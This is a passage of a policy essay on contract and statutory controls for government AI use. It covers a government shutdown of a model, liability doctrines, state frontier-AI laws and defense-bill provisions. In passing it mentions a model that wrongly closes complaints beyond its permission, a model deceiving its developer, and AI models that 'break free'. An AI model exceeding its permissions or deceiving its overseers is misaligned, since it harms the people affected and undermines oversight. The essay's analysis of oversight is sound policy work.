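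Officials acted on a finding about the model's capabilities, after the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to write exploit code. Anthropic's own tests showed that less capable models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. A capability-contingent clause would have set out in advance how to settle that disagreement. Instead, the government chose the trigger, judged whether it had been met and decided the consequence, with no published threshold and no independent review before the shutdown.

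To get its models back, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, share information about new ways around its safeguards, and give the government access to frontier models before release. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls "should circumstances change", but did not define which changes would count. The government therefore used export law to obtain several things that an agency would normally have to bargain for in a contract.

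Customers had no part in the deal and got no notice of the shutdown. If the document reader had used Fable 5, the interim rule in the illustrative clause would have allowed analysts to keep using it, but the model was no longer running. Spencer Fane advises customers to require a tested backup model and to set out in advance whether payments stop when a government order makes the main model unavailable.

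#### Who pays when the government gets in the way

An integrator that lost Fable 5 on June 12 would probably not have been in breach, because the standard commercial clause excuses a contractor when an act of the government, in its "sovereign or contractual capacity", prevents performance. But the integrator might not recover its losses.

Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government generally isn't liable under a contract when its public and general acts as a lawmaker or regulator interfere with that contract. The classic case is *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). A merchant bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, and another part of the government then barred silk from rail freight. The price fell before his silk arrived. The Supreme Court refused him compensation because the freight ban applied to everyone, not just to his purchase.

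The doctrine is weaker when the government acts mainly to escape its own promises. The June order is a mixed case. It named one company, so it was less general than a freight ban, but it covered that company's customers everywhere and didn't obviously save the government money on a contract. If an agency uses the doctrine as a defense, the outcome may depend on whether officials can show a security reason unrelated to the contract. A vendor can reduce the uncertainty by negotiating a specific term on who bears the cost of such an order, under which the government could still switch the model off but might have to pay.

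### People with no claim

The person whose complaint the model wrongly closed didn't sign the contract, and courts usually let outsiders enforce a government contract only if the parties clearly meant to give them that right. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped a county from suing drug companies for charging its clinics more than the companies' agreements with the government allowed, even though the price limits were supposed to help those clinics.

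The complainant may have other rights, such as an appeal within the agency. An appeal could get the complaint reopened, but it would concern how the complaint was handled, not whether the agency skipped a test or ignored a threshold. The complainant would probably never learn that the threshold existed.

Someone the government surveils in breach of a contract is in a worse position. The Fourth Amendment and privacy laws may protect them whatever the contract allows, but the person first has to show that the surveillance affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls, because they couldn't prove that it was or soon would be. If the model runs on a classified network, neither the person nor the developer is likely to have that proof.

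Foreigners whom the military targets with a model's help have almost no way to get an American court to hear their case. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a suit brought by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed. The owners said the government had wrongly linked them to terrorism, but the judges held that courts could not review the decision to strike. A contract that required a targeting model to pass a reliability test would not change that, even if the military had skipped the test.

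A clause can give some of these people a limited remedy without letting them sue. The document-reading contract could require the agency to reopen every complaint that the model closed without permission, tell each person what happened, and send a report to the agency's inspector general. The integrator would have to keep the logs that identify those complaints.

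## Should these rules be set by contract or by law?

Law is better suited to setting a few minimum rules about dangerous capabilities, and contracts to specifying what happens to a particular service when a model develops one. A contract is quick to write and can be fitted closely to the agency's work, but it binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without telling the public. American law now requires the largest AI developers to disclose a good deal about their models, but it gives government buyers little help in deciding when a model has become too capable for the rules in their contracts.

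### The case against regulation by contract

Tillipman uses the term "regulation by contract" for the current approach, in which the rules for military AI increasingly come from agreements with individual vendors. She considers this inadequate for governing surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence work. Her argument rests mainly on four premises.

Contract terms bind only the parties that sign them. OpenAI's agreement limits the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models for surveillance, but an officer could run the same task on another company's model under a contract without that limit. A statute would cover the use of either model.

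The parties also negotiate in private. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their agreement in a few days, and Sam Altman later admitted that it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI did not say whether it had signed a FAR contract, an other transaction agreement or something else, so outsiders couldn't tell which dispute rules applied.

Private parties can also rewrite their terms quickly. OpenAI announced its surveillance amendment three days after the deal. Tillipman points out that public anger prompted it, not a formal legal review. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott had helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. The amendment tightened the contract, but a later one could loosen it just as quickly, and the public couldn't oppose a change it didn't know about.

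Her last premise is that the buyer interprets the contract first and the contractor's remedies come too late. Her criticism of any-lawful-use terms rests on the same premise.

Tillipman adds that the administration is removing many standard rules from the FAR at the same time. With fewer default rules, more depends on what each agency and vendor negotiate.

### What contracts do better

Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), by contrast, argued in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* that agencies can write responsible-use terms into AI contracts without waiting for legislation, and can tailor them to a particular agency and use. A vendor that changes its practices for the government may use the new practices with its private customers too.

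Events since then support their point about speed. GSA's clause took effect less than eight months after its first draft. By contrast, the defense act Congress passed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. At the recent pace of one record-setting model every six weeks, about 13 would come out before the framework was due.

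An agency can also tailor a contract to its own needs. Congress couldn't sensibly pass a law that stops a model from closing complaints once it completes 87 of 200 office tasks, because that number depends on one office's work and the agency may want to change it after a year.

Government purchasing can also spread a rule well beyond the company that signs the contract. In her June article, Tillipman describes an Energy Department clause on "unbiased AI" that also applies to subcontractors at every tier. The department treats compliance as "material" to winning the contract and being paid. She also describes how FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, began as White House guidance, became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and later became law. An agency could introduce a capability-contingent clause in similar stages. It might first give higher ratings to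 bidders that offer early access to successor models, then require that access once most bidders could provide it.

Tillipman accepts that procurement has this power over suppliers, but complains that it is "weak at constraining what the government does with these tools". So with a capability-contingent clause, an agency can fairly easily get a vendor to promise to submit each new model for testing, but the vendor will have much more trouble holding the agency to a promise not to use a model before it passes.

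Two of her four premises therefore seem weaker than the other two. Contracts don't have to be secret, since GSA published its drafts and revised them after public comment. Legislation isn't fully open either. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the Senate Armed Services Committee worked on this year's defense bill almost entirely in closed session, although it published the text before any vote by the full Senate. Officials are also the first to interpret a statute, especially when its subject is classified. A clause tied to a test score leaves them less to interpret than one tied to the word "lawful".

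But a contract can't bind a vendor that hasn't signed it, and the parties can always agree to weaken it. Those are good reasons to put at least some limits into law. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic, that a supplier shouldn't decide the military's rules, also supports legislation, because if Congress set the limit, the vendor would only be following the law.

Legislation would also help agencies that negotiate badly. In her March article on GSA's clause, Tillipman says the best argument for a demanding standard clause is that most agencies lack the technical and contractual skill to manage with less. She would rather build that skill than use one overloaded clause to make up for the lack of it. Until agencies have that skill, an agency that had to write its own test for software attacks would probably write a poor one.

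### Evidence that other laws already produce

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that produce information an agency could use. The table shows what each law offers a federal buyer and where it falls short.

| Law | In force | What a contract could use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Gives way to a conflicting federal contract |
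| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Misses smaller developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits | No audits until 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 for the Commission's powers | Evaluations of general-purpose models | Excludes systems used only for defense or national security |

California's law gives the most support to a contract that relies on a company's safety framework. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. However, the developer can still weaken its own thresholds. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, so an agency would have no claim of its own under the statute.

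The law covers very few of the ways the document reader could fail. California's threshold for a catastrophe is about the same as the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state requires reports only of incidents that involve a death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It would not require a report if a model wrongly closed 300 complaints.

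Supplying the Pentagon with a custom model such as Claude Gov probably counts as deployment under California's law, because the Pentagon is a separate organization from the developer. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract required a vendor to keep an incident secret, the contract would probably override the law. Before relying on the New York and Illinois laws, an agency should check them for similar exceptions.

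New York's 72-hour deadline is the most useful of these for early warning. Like California, New York places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A small company that builds a very capable model, or one that gives its model away, may fall outside both laws.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit can help an agency decide whether to trust a developer's account of its safeguards. But if the agency receives a successor model in March and the audit in December, it can't use the audit to decide whether to activate the model.

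Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and test it to check compliance or investigate serious risks. It can also restrict sales and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's military exclusion wouldn't matter to a civilian agency whose document reader uses an ordinary commercial model also sold in Europe. However, the Commission would test the model without the agency's case system attached, and an American agency has no right to see the results.

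A contract can fill part of that gap. It could require the contractor to give the agency a copy of any incident report, audit or regulator's decision about the model within two days of the developer sending or receiving it. This requirement would be useful even under California's law, because the state exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The integrator would need the same promise from the developer, which might refuse to share a confidential audit.

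None of these laws sets a capability threshold at which a buyer must change its rules. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) liken the Pentagon's new assessment framework to the California and New York laws because Congress ordered a process without saying how well a model must perform. They also warn that Congress might use this year's defense bill to override state AI laws. Negotiators dropped an earlier attempt shortly before last year's bill passed. A contract that depends on a state report should therefore require the vendor to keep supplying the information even if the state law no longer applies.

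### What Congress has already ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act is an annual defense policy bill, one of the few that Congress almost always passes. The fiscal 2026 version, now law, already uses statute to shape contracts. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI systems, covering dangers such as insider threats and tampering by an adversary. The Pentagon must then amend the DFARS or take similar action to apply the standards to contractors. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts.

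The same method would work for a capability threshold. Congress would order the rule, specialists would write the details, and contracting officers would insert the resulting clause without negotiating it each time.

Section 1533 created the team that is writing the assessment framework due in June 2027. The framework must include performance standards and testing procedures, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The framework could eventually give Pentagon contracts a common test. But the duty to assess "major" systems covers only those with at least 500 users a year and excludes systems still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A targeting tool used by 40 officers, for example, could be exempt.

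According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, intelligence agencies have a related duty to track the performance of the AI they buy, and section 6603 calls for testing standards for models that are also widely available to the public. The article calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the guidance the Biden White House issued in 2024.

### The 2027 defense bill

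The next bill would go further, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. The Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 on June 10. The House passed its own in July by 216 to 212, according to *NDAA Buyback Fight Moves to the Senate* by the CHRO Association, which expected a final bill in November or December. The two chambers had not settled on a text by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft.

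Several Senate provisions would set contract terms directly. According to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*, the Pentagon would have to buy AI hardware and cloud services competitively and favor technology that works with several vendors. Under the same provisions, its contractors could not use its information to train commercial products. These terms would make it easier for the Pentagon to leave a vendor whose successor model it didn't want.

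In the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), section 1654, on biosecurity requirements for buying "covered" AI models, comes closest to a capability-contingent rule because it would make the conditions of a purchase depend on whether a model falls into a defined class. Other sections cover security standards for AI agents, a "bill of materials" for AI, and reporting on other transaction agreements.

The House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, an early draft of its bill, included a section limiting certain contract clauses for commercial products and services. Such limits protect vendors from heavy government paperwork, but they could also block a capability-contingent clause unless Congress made an exception for it.

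#### Weapons and human control

The Senate committee's bill would write much of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law, including its review process. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The House bill would require the Pentagon to update its own policy, which leaves the Pentagon more discretion.

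The most promising proposal for a capability-contingent clause is a shared repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Under a contract alone, an agency learns mainly from its own accidents, but with a shared record, a failure in one program could trigger a retest in every program that used the same model.

The committee would make the Pentagon's director of operational testing responsible for checking that these systems work against an enemy who adapts to them. The director's office may struggle to do this, however. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

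Some senators want certain bans to stay in place no matter how good the models become. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, proposes prohibiting AI in three military uses, including the launch of nuclear weapons, and argues that some decisions must remain with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". The Senate committee included a ban on AI deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

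Slotkin's argument sets a sensible limit on capability-contingent clauses. They make sense when the objection to a use is that the model makes too many mistakes, because testing can eventually show that a model is accurate enough. But no test result can address the objection that a person should bear responsibility for the decision. Congress should settle when that responsibility is required, and the question should not be reopened in a contract whenever a better model arrives.

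The defense bill would do little for civilian agencies. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 8516, has a title on federal AI governance, procurement and security, including federal standards for AI. For now, the agency with the document reader would have to rely mainly on GSA's clause and whatever terms it can negotiate.

### Dividing the work between law and contract

The two tools could share the job. The table is an illustration of how Congress might divide it.

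| Question | Minimum set by law | Details set by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Which abilities count? | A short list of dangerous ones, such as breaking into protected computers | Those that matter for the job, such as closing complaints |
| Who must disclose them? | The developer, even if it has no government contract | The contractor, for the version the agency uses |
| Who judges? | A public body and the laboratories it accredits | One of those laboratories, working on a copy of the agency's system |
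| What follows? | A retest and a senior official's written approval | Permissions, price, deadlines and interim rules |

The law has to include a minimum consequence for crossing the capability threshold. If Congress fixed only the threshold, the disclosure requirements and who decides whether it has been crossed, an agency in a hurry could write a contract in which crossing it led only to an e-mail.

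Suppose the document reader's successor can break into well-protected computers. The developer would have to report this to the public body, and an accredited laboratory would confirm it. By law, the model would stay off the agency's network until a senior official approved the connection. Under the contract, analysts could keep using the model on an isolated computer at the old price. If the successor could only close complaints, it would cross no legal threshold, and the whole rule would have to be in the contract.

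This arrangement would fix several weaknesses of a purely contractual clause. A developer couldn't win business by offering to drop the minimum, because no developer would have the power to drop it. An integrator wouldn't have to press a much larger developer for test results, since the law would require the developer to provide them. A vendor would no longer risk the government's anger by asking for the limit, as Anthropic did. The agency and the contractor couldn't quietly amend the threshold.

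A threshold written into a statute could soon be out of date, and Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. Congress could set capability thresholds to expire in the same way, while describing each ability in words and letting the public body choose the tests. If Congress then failed to renew the law, the legal minimum would lapse, but a contract could guard against this by keeping the threshold for the rest of its term.

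Developers beyond the reach of American law are harder to deal with. A foreign company that gives away its model, as the maker of GLM 5.3 does, may never file a report. The public body would need the power and money to test such models without waiting for one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the most likely candidate for this role, currently has too little power and money to do so.

The mixed design also depends on Congress passing something useful, and the current bills are only partly encouraging. Liang notes that the Senate committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than other proposals from Democratic senators, and the House would leave more to the Pentagon. An agency that needs a clause this year should write one now and add that any stricter legal threshold will apply when it takes effect.

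### What secrecy would still hide

A published threshold wouldn't show the public whether the military was respecting it. The contract could remain unpublished, the use could be classified, and the laboratory would have good reason to keep its test questions private. If an official approved a dangerous model for a secret program, people outside the program might not even know that the model had needed approval.

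The government and AI companies may also agree on safeguards outside contract and statute. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were criticizing its approach as "ad-hoc". If such measures changed what a model would refuse, an agency could be using a product with limits that were not described in its contract or in public law.

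Congress can reduce this problem without publishing military secrets. Section 1061 of the 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days when it waives its autonomous weapons policy. The notice must be unclassified and include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration, with any classified details in an annex. A law on capability thresholds could require the same notice whenever an official lets an agency use a model that failed its test.

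Such a notice goes to Congress, so the public would still depend on lawmakers to read it and object. It can also become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send an update if a waiver outlasts its expected end date, and they recommend that Congress require one. Without that requirement, an official could say a waiver will last 90 days, leave it in place for three years, and never have to explain why.
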